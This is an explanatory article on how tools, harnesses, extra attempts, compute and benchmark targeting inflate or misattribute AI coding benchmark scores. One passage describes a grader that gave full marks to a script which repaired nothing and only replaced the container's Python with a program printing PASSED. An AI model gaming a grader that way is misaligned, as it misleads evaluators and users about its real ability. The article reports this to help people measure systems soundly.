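# How tools, tuning and benchmark targeting raise AI coding scores

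## What goes into a coding benchmark score

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. AI companies run their language models on these tasks and publish the share solved, usually as a single percentage. The best-known family is SWE-bench (short for software engineering benchmark), which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). Its tasks are bugs and feature requests from real software projects, and many later benchmarks copy its format.

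A model's score on a coding benchmark depends on the model itself, the benchmark's tasks, the software used to run the model, how much computation it can use, and who measures the result.

### One task from start to finish

Projects on GitHub, a website that hosts open-source code, keep public lists of bug reports and feature requests, called issues. A developer who fixes an issue submits a pull request, which is a set of changes to the code, often with new tests, that the project's maintainers review before merging. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, it changed the project's test files, and at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks, each with a known human solution (the reference patch) and tests that check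 whether the issue is resolved.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces one of these tasks as an example of a good one. It comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed when given the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, instead of returning the formula. The issue is a few lines long and contains a title, the code that triggers the crash, and the error message. A programmer can guess from the title alone that the function uses a variable called `kern` before giving it a value.

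The evaluators set up a container, a sealed-off environment with all the software the project needs, and install SymPy in it as it stood just before the fix. The model gets this copy of the repository (the project's full set of files) and the text of the issue, which is what a maintainer of the project would have had, as Brand and Denain point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). The model cannot see the reference patch or the tests that decide the grade. The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average reference patch edits about 33 of them.

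A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run programs. This software is called a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), and it also gives the model instructions, tools and memory. The term "coding agent" usually means a model working inside a harness. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command.

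Here is an illustrative run on the `kernS` task. The model requests a search for the word `kernS`, and the harness returns a file name and a line number. The model opens that part of the file, runs the user's example and gets the same crash. It then edits the function so that `kern` always has a value, and runs the example again. When the example returns the correct formula, the model ends the run. The harness saves the difference between the old and new files as the patch, which is the only thing that should count.

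The grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it; here they include a check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 tests per task in this second group. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes; otherwise the attempt scores zero.

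A model can come very close to a correct fix and still fail. In another task from the same benchmark, the documentation tool Sphinx formatted a heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained found the right function, but its change made the function behave as if the setting were always on, so the patch failed a hidden test that ran with the setting off. This was in 2023, before agent loops were common. The researchers gave the model the relevant files, and it wrote its patch in one attempt without being able to run any code.

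### Five inputs behind one percentage

The published score is the number of resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks. When the agent gets one attempt per task, this is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Some results instead use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave an unbiased estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Brand and Denain recommend watching pass@1 because it is closer to what someone using a coding tool experiences.

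Five inputs determine a coding benchmark score: the tasks, the model, the harness, the attempts and computing resources allowed, and the grader. Changing any one of them can change the score, even if the other four stay the same.

The choice of tasks can change a score substantially. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and it threw out 68.3% of them. One rejected task required the agent to produce a warning whose exact wording the issue never mentioned. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned set of 500 tasks, compared with 16% on the original set in the same harness. OpenAI accepted that an easier mix of tasks might explain part of the difference. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

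Scores reported under the same benchmark name can cover different sets of tasks. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI's own runs use 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Even the model's name in a results table does not fully identify what was tested, because several companies may host the same open model and their versions do not always behave alike. When Epoch AI tested open models on a science quiz, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. At one host, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the model, so "low", "medium" and "high" all performed the same.

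Harnesses differ mainly in the tools they offer. SWE-agent, an academic harness, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks the code for errors. Mini-swe-agent, a simpler version, offers only a command line. Claude Code and Codex are commercial harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Brand and Denain saw some models fail tasks only because they could not correctly call the tools of an unfamiliar harness. Depending on the model, the choice of harness can change the score by many points or hardly at all.

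Evaluators use "budget" to mean everything that limits how long and how often the agent may try, whether in minutes, steps, words of reasoning or number of attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark in the SWE-bench format, allowed 50 minutes per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit on 78 of 642 tasks. On 65 of them, the patch it had written by the deadline passed. The other 13 counted as failures, so more time could have raised its score by at most about two percentage points.

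Errors in the grader can also distort a score. Dan and colleagues found that an older grading program could not insert the hidden tests if the agent had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. Two models lost a combined 44 runs for this reason, regardless of the quality of their patches. The same program also gave full marks to a script that repaired nothing and only replaced the container's copy of Python with a program that prints the word PASSED.

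Public tables tend to obscure most of this. For instance, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page ranks entries by model name. Only the footnotes explain that some entries had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns (rounds of the loop) while others had 250 turns and no cost cap, and that an asterisk marks entries that used mini-swe-agent. In one version of the table, the top five entries all have the asterisk and none of the twenty below them do. Those five may well be the best models, but we can't tell from the table because they also used a different harness from the entries below them.

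Some evaluators are more careful to distinguish a model from the system it runs in. Dan and colleagues report each result for a "system", meaning a combination of model, harness and reasoning setting. The SWE-bench site has a full leaderboard, where very different kinds of system compete, and a separate "Bash Only" view for comparing models.

### When a higher score misleads

Developers who want a better score can work on any of the five inputs. Benchmark targeting means choosing training, tools or settings because they raise the score on a particular benchmark. This isn't inherently wrong, because a search tool that a team adds to do better on SWE-bench may also help the programmers who later use the product.

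A higher score counts as inflated here only when it gives people a false belief. Inflation has two forms, which need different checks.

Misattribution means crediting the model with a gain that came from its tools, budget or harness. Suppose a company's old model scored 60% and its new one scores 70%, and the company announces that the new model is ten points better. But the new model ran in a new harness and had twice as much time. When an engineer gives the old model the same harness and time, it scores 69%, so nine of the ten points came from those changes. Customers who buy the whole package will still get more bugs fixed, but those who plug the new model into their own software will gain much less than the announcement suggested.

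Non-transfer means that a gain on the benchmark does not appear on new tasks of the kind the benchmark is meant to represent. Suppose another company keeps its harness and budget fixed and trains its model on thousands of old bugs from the same twelve Python projects that SWE-bench draws on. The model's score rises from 60% to 75%. On a few hundred new bugs from projects the company never used, however, it solves 45%, the same share as before the extra training. The gain is correctly credited to the model, since the training did change it, but the model improved only on those twelve projects and not at fixing bugs in general.

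A single announcement can have both problems. But a score that rises because of a new tool isn't inflated if the announcement names the tool and the gain holds up on new tasks.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is much older than language models. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975.

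The same argument applies to coding. A human fixed the `kernS` bug years ago, so fixing it again is of no use in itself. The score on old bugs is useful because it tends to go along with skill at fixing new ones, which is what people care about. Once a team sets out to raise the score, it will look for the easiest ways to do so. Some of these also improve the skill, but others improve only the score, and each time a team uses one of those, the score becomes a slightly worse guide to the skill.

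Developers can easily tune a system to a public benchmark because they can download the tasks, run them many times, read through the failures and adjust. They also have a commercial reason to do so. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes SWE-bench Verified scores as a fixture of launch posts, sales presentations and executive briefings, and cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Even without cheating, a team that tries ten harness settings and keeps the best one has begun to fit its system to the test.

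The law describes a tendency, though, and gives no way to calculate how far a particular score has drifted from the skill behind it, so inflation in coding scores has to be measured case by case. Benchmarks have also done a lot of good. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls them the rulers of AI "in both senses of the word", because they both measure the field and steer it. It profiles the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who thinks benchmarks are badly broken but has studied why they still drove progress.

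### From HumanEval to SWE-Bench Pro V2

Coding benchmarks eventually reach saturation, when the leading systems score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark hardly separates them. That maximum may be below 100%, because some tasks have faulty tests that reject correct answers. The field has gone through so many benchmarks in five years partly because of saturation, faulty tasks and leaked answers.

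In July 2021, Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems they wrote by hand. They judged each answer by running it against tests, at a time when researchers mostly compared an answer's text with a reference solution. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, replaced short exercises with repairs in large codebases. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

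SWE-bench Verified added the human screening in August 2024. It became a standard figure in model releases, but OpenAI, its creator, dropped it in February 2026 with *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Deng, Da and colleagues had already released a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and its reference patches average 107 lines across four files. Some tasks come from startups' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-5 had the highest score at the time, 23.3%.

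Terminal-Bench, by Mike Merrill and colleagues (2026), widened the range of tasks from repairing a repository to many kinds of difficult command-line work. It is now in its fourth major version, which is one of the comparison benchmarks in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin.

SWE-Bench Pro had faults too, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Dan and colleagues released a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. They fixed or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, blocked the agents' internet access except for the connection to the model, and graded every patch in a fresh container. The best system resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the benchmark was nearly saturated for the top systems when it was released.

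## What attaching a Python interpreter does to a score

Interpreter access means the harness lets a model run code, usually Python, and read the output before it answers. The resulting error messages, printed values and test results are called execution feedback. Coding agents normally have interpreter access, but many published scores come from models that had to answer without running any code.

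The effect of tools on a score varies widely with the task. Access to a terminal raised the contest ratings of two OpenAI models by 159 and 286 points, and access to Python removed more than nine tenths of another model's errors on a mathematics contest. But when researchers barred coding agents from running a project's tests while fixing bugs, the success rate fell by only about one percentage point.

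A Python interpreter can help a model by computing the answer for it, returning errors for it to repair, or letting it test its solution before submitting it.

### Running a program instead of predicting its output

In an output-prediction task, a model reads a short program and an input, and has to state what the program will return. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built a benchmark of 800 such tasks from Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. They kept only functions that, in their view, a good programmer could work through in a minute or so. Here is one of them, with the code slightly shortened:

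```
def f(text):
    text = text.rstrip("a")
    return text.rstrip("e")
```

A model without tools has to work out for itself what two steps of Python code do to the input `"xxxxaaee"`. The first step, `rstrip("a")`, removes any a's from the right-hand end of the text. The text ends in e, so this step removes nothing. The second step removes the two e's and leaves `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, which would be right if the steps ran in the opposite order.

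A model with an interpreter copies the function into a file, adds the line `print(f("xxxxaaee"))` and has the harness run it. The harness returns `xxxxaa`, and the model gives that as its answer without having to work out what `rstrip` does. Gu and colleagues made their answer key the same way, by running each function, so a model with an interpreter could score close to 100% with very little ability to reason about code. The test measures that ability only if the model has no tools.

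Models can get part of the same benefit by writing out the intermediate steps. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 81% when it reasoned in writing first. Newer models reason at much greater length and do better, but they still make errors on long programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers 400 cases from longer programs, mostly solutions to contest problems, each with one input that leads to a short run and one that leads to a long run. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a high reasoning setting and without tools, correctly predicted 93.0% of the final outputs for the short runs and 77.0% for the long ones. At its minimal reasoning setting, the figures were 46% and 33%.

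One of these programs repeats the same few additions for every character in a string of zeros and ones. The answer is 9 for a five-character string and 251,502 for one with 1,002 characters. A computer finishes both almost instantly, but a model that can't run the code has about 200 times as many steps to get right on the longer string. Longer inputs also tend to produce bigger numbers and different paths through the code, so length may not explain the whole drop. The hardest cases came from a library routine that finds the minimum-cost flow through a network. The best model setting got 6 of 120 questions right and the other six settings got none, although anyone with an interpreter could have answered them all.

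This skill may not matter much for an agent that can run code. The same paper describes an experiment from Meta's Code World Model project, in which researchers trained a small model on step-by-step records of Python programs running. Its score on CRUXEval output prediction rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but after further training it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.6% without those records. The experiment used only one small model, so it doesn't show that predicting outputs never helps with repairing software.

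The idea of handing calculations to Python is older than coding agents. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) traces it to two methods, PAL (program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts. In both, the model answers an arithmetic problem by writing a short program, which Python then runs. The model still has to understand the problem well enough to write the right program, but it can no longer make arithmetic mistakes because Python does the calculation.

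### Repairing errors and checking a solution

Running code can show the model that its program is wrong, but it can't simply produce the answer to most coding tasks, because those require a working program.

Contest problems usually come with a few sample inputs and their correct outputs. A model with a terminal can compile its program, run it on the samples and compare the outputs. If the compiler reports an undeclared variable on line 12, the model declares it and tries again. If the program outputs 7 for a sample whose correct output is 8, the mismatch shows that something is wrong before the model submits, and the sample gives it a small case to work through.

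Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, studied a model that could not run its code. A team that included medallists from programming olympiads examined 125 rejected submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. The model had 45 more submissions than the humans that failed on the sample inputs printed in the problem. Unlike the humans, it could not run the samples before submitting. Not all of those failures were easy to fix. The model also made 34 more errors than the humans in the basic logic of its algorithms, and a failed sample reveals such an error without suggesting a better algorithm.

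Sample tests are few and often simple, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. The usual remedy is to check it against a second program that is slow but almost certainly correct. Zheng and colleagues describe a contest problem that suits this method well. Given two strings of zeros and ones, the program must find the fewest digits to flip so that the shorter string appears somewhere inside the longer one. The obvious solution slides the short string along the long one and counts the mismatches at each position, but this takes far too long when the strings have a million digits, as they can here. The fast solution uses the Fourier transform to get all the counts at once, but it's easy to get the positions off by one.

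A model with an interpreter can write both a slow, reliable program and a fast one, then compare their outputs, which programmers call stress testing. It runs both programs on thousands of random inputs, such as strings of ten digits, that are short enough for even the slow program to finish immediately. If the outputs differ, the model has a small input on which the fast program fails. It fixes the program and repeats the comparison until the outputs match, then submits the fast version.

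Brute force can also help a model find the idea behind a solution. In another problem, "Colouring Game", two players take turns painting neighbouring cells white, and the winner depends on a table of values with one entry for each length of row. Beyond a certain length, the table repeats every 34 entries. This pattern is very hard to see from the rules, but a model can notice it by running a short program that prints the first few hundred values.

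Researchers were already studying such loops in 2023. In Reflexion, a method from that year, a model that fails writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in view. Other groups worked on "self-repair", where the model sees the error messages from its own code. These methods are easy to overrate because each repair takes another round of generation, which could have been used for a fresh attempt. A fair comparison gives repair and fresh attempts equal computing resources. Otherwise the benefit of trying again gets counted as a benefit of the feedback.

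### The gpt-oss models with and without a terminal

The best way to measure the value of a tool is to test the same model on the same problems with and without it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports this comparison for two open models, a larger and a smaller one, both trained to work with and without tools. The problems came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The Codeforces tool was a terminal, which lets a model do more than run Python.

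The table shows each score without tools, then with tools, at three settings for how long the model reasons. Codeforces scores are ratings and AIME scores are percentages.

| Test and model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, 120b | 1595 → 1653 (+58) | 2205 → 2365 (+160) | 2463 → 2622 (+159) |
| Codeforces, 20b | 1366 → 1251 (−115) | 1998 → 2064 (+66) | 2230 → 2516 (+286) |
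| AIME 2025, 120b | 50.4 → 72.9 (+22.5) | 80.0 → 91.6 (+11.6) | 92.5 → 97.9 (+5.4) |
| AIME 2025, 20b | 37.1 → 57.5 (+20.4) | 72.1 → 90.4 (+18.3) | 91.7 → 98.7 (+7.0) |

Codeforces ratings follow the Elo system, which comes from chess. Under that system, a contestant with rating *a* should beat a contestant with rating *b* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

For the larger model at high effort, the gap is 159 points. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.3975)), so the version with a terminal should win about 71% of matches against the version without one. The smaller model's gap of 286 points corresponds to about 84%. These percentages come from the ratings, since OpenAI didn't run such matches. The same formula applies to problems. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own, and about a 71% chance if the problem is rated 159 points lower.

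At high effort, the smaller model with a terminal (2516) has a higher rating than the larger model without one (2463). Anyone who compared those two numbers without knowing about the terminal would wrongly conclude that the smaller model is the stronger programmer.

The terminal didn't always help. At low effort, the smaller model scored 115 points lower with it. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, and the table has no margins of error, so some of it could be noise. Another plausible explanation is that the model used much of its brief reasoning to operate the terminal.

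As the model reasons for longer, the gain from tools shrinks on AIME but mostly grows on Codeforces. A likely reason is that a short script often computes an AIME answer outright, which helps most when the model has reasoned little. At high effort the model already scores over 90% on AIME, so it has little left to gain. On Codeforces the model has to decide what to test and work out why a test failed, and both take reasoning.

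For questions that need little calculation, tools make almost no difference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the larger model at high effort scored 80.1% without tools and 80.9% with them.

OpenAI's charts for these models show how easily a score gain can be misattributed. One puts o4-mini at 2719 near the older o3-mini at 2073. According to the labels under the bars, o4-mini had a terminal and o3-mini did not, so the 646-point difference reflects both the newer model and the tool. The AIME chart is headed "With Tools", but an asterisk marks o3-mini because it had none. OpenAI disclosed all of this, but someone who copies the numbers into a slide may well lose the labels.

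### o4-mini and the missing 385 points

OpenAI's rating of 2719 for o4-mini also prompted the best-known attempt by outside researchers to estimate how much a tool contributes. Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other leading contests while the contests were running, so that no solutions were online yet. The models had to answer each problem with a C++ program, without a terminal or web search. With one attempt, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting reached 2116, about 600 points below OpenAI's figure.

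OpenAI's figure of 2719 came from a model with terminal access and, according to Zheng and colleagues, more than one attempt per problem. They first tested how much the extra attempts could explain by running o4-mini at medium effort. Its rating was 1793 with one attempt per problem and rose by 541 points to 2334 with ten, where it levelled off. That left a gap of 385 points, which they round to 400. They conjecture that this gap is "largely attributable" to the terminal and other tools.

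Under the Elo formula, a 385-point advantage corresponds to a win rate of about 90%. The gpt-oss results make it plausible that a terminal adds a few hundred points. But Zheng and colleagues got the 385 by subtraction, so it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two tests.

One such difference is the reasoning setting. On a single attempt, o4-mini scored 323 points more at high effort than at medium. If OpenAI used high effort, that could explain a large part of the gap. Zheng and colleagues could not check this properly. They stopped at three attempts because each pass at high effort cost about $200 and the very long reasoning made the runs unstable.

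Ratings also depend on how they are calculated. Human contestants lose points for being slow. Zheng and colleagues write that some technical reports give ratings calculated as if the model typed infinitely fast, which adds 200 to 300 points. They say their own method removes the effect of speed, but they don't say whether OpenAI's figure includes this boost. If it does, the terminal and everything else account for only the remaining 85 to 185 points.

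The choice of contests also affects the rating. The rating of o4-mini at high effort fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over a series of recent contests. Zheng and colleagues suspect that problem setters had begun to write problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, to discourage cheating. Ratings from two tests that use different contests can easily differ by a few hundred points.

The terminal could therefore account for most of the 385 points or for very few of them. To find out, someone would have to run o4-mini with a terminal on the same problems and calculate its rating the same way. *LiveCodeBench Pro* goes further than this evidence allows when its abstract attributes high performance largely to "implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning".

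Zheng and colleagues also found that o4-mini at high effort, when run without tools, wrote an unusually large number of programs that did not compile, which complicates comparisons like this. They offer two possible reasons. Its training may have encouraged confident guesses that sometimes contain syntax errors, or it may have had a compiler during training that caught its small mistakes, so it was under little pressure to write correct code the first time.

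Both explanations are conjectures. If the compiler explanation is right, part of the gap between scores with and without tools arises because a model that has had a terminal does worse without it than a similar model that never had one. A test without tools would then be a poor measure of what the model knows.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b calls a tool named `apply_patch` every time it edits a file, even if the harness has no such tool. Without any tool definitions, it still tries to call tools from its training. This shows that behavior learned in training with tools persists when an evaluator removes them, but it doesn't confirm the compiler conjecture, which concerns errors in the code itself.

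The 2025 ratings are also a poor guide to today's models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that the open model GLM 5.2 solves 83.8% of the LiveCodeBench Pro problems it tests on one attempt, and gpt-oss-120b solves 66.4%.

### Python in a contest meant for pencil and paper

The clearest example of an interpreter raising a score comes from a math competition rather than coding. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% on AIME 2025 without Python and 99.5% with it. The gain was only 6.8 percentage points, but it cut the error rate from 7.3% to 0.5%. When OpenAI announced the model, it warned against comparing the 99.5% with the scores of models without tools.

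A few months later xAI reported that Grok 4 scored higher on AIME and on HMMT, a similar contest, when it had Python. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned but did not control, objected to giving the model Python at all. Contest writers design problems for people to solve by hand, and don't try to keep them difficult for someone who can program.

Problem 15 from AIME 2025 shows what Epoch AI had in mind. The task is to count the ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), each at most 3⁶ = 729, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187. At the time, none of the models in Epoch AI's data had solved it without tools. By hand it requires a careful argument about the remainders that cubes can leave. With Python it takes four lines:

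```
from collections import Counter
n, m = 3**6, 3**7
count = Counter(c**3 % m for c in range(1, n + 1))
print(sum(count[-(a**3 + b**3) % m] for a in range(1, n + 1) for b in range(1, n + 1)))
```

The third line records how many values of c leave each remainder. The last line goes through all 531,441 pairs of a and b and looks up how many values of c complete each pair. The program prints 885,735 and contains almost none of the mathematics the problem is supposed to test.

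Codeforces is different because human contestants have compilers and can run whatever they like on their own computers. The problems are hard even with those tools. A model without a terminal lacks tools that its human rivals have, so a rating with a terminal is arguably the fairer comparison with people. To judge whether a tool setting is reasonable, evaluators should ask whether the problems stay hard with the tool. The answer doesn't settle whether the resulting gain counts as the model's own ability.

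### Fixing bugs without running the tests

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Run or Not to Run* that coding agents perform almost the same on SWE-bench whether or not they can run the project they are repairing.

The researchers started with 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, with averages from 2 to 19 depending on the agent and model. The researchers then ran three agents on 200 tasks under five sets of rules, from no test runs at all to unlimited runs. In the strictest version, they told the agents not to run tests or project scripts and left out the other software that each project needs, so any agent that tried anyway got an error.

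Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 63% of the bugs under the strictest rules and 64% with unlimited runs. The difference averaged 1.25 percentage points across Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and was not statistically significant. A much weaker open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in a harness called OpenCode, fixed 10% either way. Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) when it could not run the tests.

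The records suggest why. The commercial agents found the right file more than 95% of the time without running anything, and in 54% to 66% of cases they edited the code only once. Between 81% and 100% of their failed patches had passed the agent's own checks. An agent that misunderstands a bug report tends to write a wrong fix and then a test that expects the same wrong behaviour, so the test passes and the agent stops. The patch then fails the hidden tests, which come from the project's maintainers, who knew what the report meant.

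By contrast, only 11% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's failed patches had passed the model's own checks. The feedback usually showed that the patch was wrong, but the model couldn't repair it.

This is good evidence that running tests adds little on this kind of task, but it is not conclusive. The agents could still do small calculations with a basic Python interpreter that ran one-line commands. With 200 tasks per agent, the comparison could miss a real difference of a few points. The commercial models may also have remembered some of the fixes from their training data, which would have reduced their need to test. Lin and colleagues tried to rule that out with the Qwen model, whose training ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified. That check is weaker than it sounds because the fixes had been public on GitHub since 2023 or earlier, although the selection of tasks was new in 2024.

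Once an agent can run code, the way it does so doesn't seem to change its score much. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex three different sets of tools, all of which let them run code: the normal set, a command line with no special tools for editing files, and a single tool that runs Python and command-line code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points on both bug repair and computation tasks. Costs differed more. On computation tasks, Claude Code cost about 25% less with the single tool than with the cheaper of the other two sets.

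An interpreter also doesn't help on tasks where the model never uses it. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark where agents complete tasks with many product-specific tools, compares runs with and without code execution. When models wrote code, one block could replace a long series of tool calls, and scores often improved. Scores stayed nearly the same when models didn't write any code.

### Agents that can't use the feedback

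Some models gain nothing from running code, even where it is essential. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents simple exercises, such as sorting a list of numbers, in four deliberately strange programming languages. Models solve these exercises almost perfectly in Python. In one of the four languages, Brainfuck, a program is a long string of punctuation marks that move a pointer along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. The agents could test programs on their own machine and had three chances to submit each solution.

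The researchers then varied how many times an agent could run the language's interpreter on each problem, from 3 to unlimited. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, another of the languages, as the limit rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom in both at every limit.

The stronger agents used the interpreter to generate Brainfuck code with Python. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed. Writing Brainfuck by hand required the model to track the pointer's position at every step, but in Python it could name the cells and reuse pieces that worked. When the researchers banned this approach, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 problems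 instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the approach on to weaker agents. Written advice made little difference, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems both before and after receiving it. When they supplied working Python code for building such generators, without any solutions to the problems, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini apparently understood the idea but could not write the code for it themselves, while Haiku 4.5 could not use the code even when it was supplied.

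A gain that one model gets from an interpreter is therefore a poor guide to what another will get. It also doesn't show whether agents benefit from the information a tool returns or from something incidental, such as spending more steps on the problem. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, used a placebo to separate the two. The study's tools search a codebase and show how its parts connect. They don't run code, but the same question applies to an interpreter.

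Bellam tested nine open models on 500 SWE-bench tasks, asking them to name the functions that needed changing but not to fix them. Each model worked with basic text search, then with the extra tools as well, and then with placebo tools that had the same names and output format but returned random functions from the same project. Bellam ran every combination five times because results varied so much between runs that a single run could hide the effect.

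The real tools raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, from 11.4% to 21.4%. The placebo, which returned random results, made no measurable difference for most models, but it made two of the small models worse, by 2.0 and 4.4 percentage points, apparently because they followed those results. So the gain came from the information the real tools returned. Part of the gain was fairly trivial, because the tools print function names in the format the answer requires, and the smallest models often got that format wrong without them. But the tools also helped all nine models when the task was only to name the right files, which doesn't depend on the format of function names.

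The largest model in the study, Qwen3-32B, gained only 2.5 points, from 28.9% to 31.4%. It usually found the right code with plain text search, so the extra tools helped little. In a harness with a cruder search, where it found the code less often, the same tools raised its score by about ten points.

In a follow-up experiment, Bellam planted the correct functions in the first search result each model saw. That raised accuracy by 21 points for Qwen3-32B but only 7 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, even though the smaller model had far more room to improve. The smaller model often submitted something else when the right answer was in the search result.

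## More attempts and more computing resources

A system will solve a task more often if it gets several attempts instead of one. The same model may also score higher if it can reason for longer or use more memory. Parallel attempts added 4.8 percentage points to one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, and looser limits on memory and processing power added about 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Extra attempts help mainly when the model can do the task but sometimes fails by chance, and when the system can recognise a correct answer it has produced.

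### Counting successes over several attempts

An evaluator could measure pass@k by making k attempts at every task and counting the tasks with at least one success, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each task and used all of them. If n is the number of attempts and c the number that passed, their estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

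where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over all tasks. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model makes five attempts and two pass. There are ten ways to pick three of the five attempts, and only one of those groups consists entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 90%.

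Calculating 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p gives answers that are too low on average. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success, which makes the true pass@3 78.4%. An evaluator who makes five attempts may see anything from zero to five successes. Averaged over all those outcomes, this calculation gives 70.0%, while the formula above gives exactly 78.4%, which is why statisticians call that formula an unbiased estimator. With 200 attempts per task, the difference is small.

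Extra attempts do little for tasks that are very easy or nearly impossible. Chen and colleagues show three problems that their model had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in one attempt. Ten attempts would raise those chances to nearly 100%, about 84% and about 5%.

More attempts can therefore raise a model's scores on two benchmarks by very different amounts, even if its pass@1 is the same on both. Suppose a model averages 40% on each. On the first, it has a 40% chance of solving each task. On the second, it has an 80% chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest.

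| Benchmark | One attempt passes | At least one of five passes | All five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance at every task | 40% | 92% | 1% |
| 80% chance at half the tasks, 0% at the others | 40% | 50% | 16% |

The 92% is 1 − 0.6⁵. The 50% is (1 − 0.2⁵)/2, and no number of attempts can take it any higher.

Bug-fixing benchmarks seem closer to the second kind. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page from a company that sells a coding agent, reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.1% for pass@1 and 81.2% for pass@3 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If the model had a 76.1% chance of solving each task on every attempt, three attempts would have solved 98.6% of them. The two figures fit a model that solves about 81% of the tasks nearly every time and the rest never much better. Luck matters more on contest problems, which helps explain why ten attempts raised o4-mini's rating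 so much on LiveCodeBench Pro.

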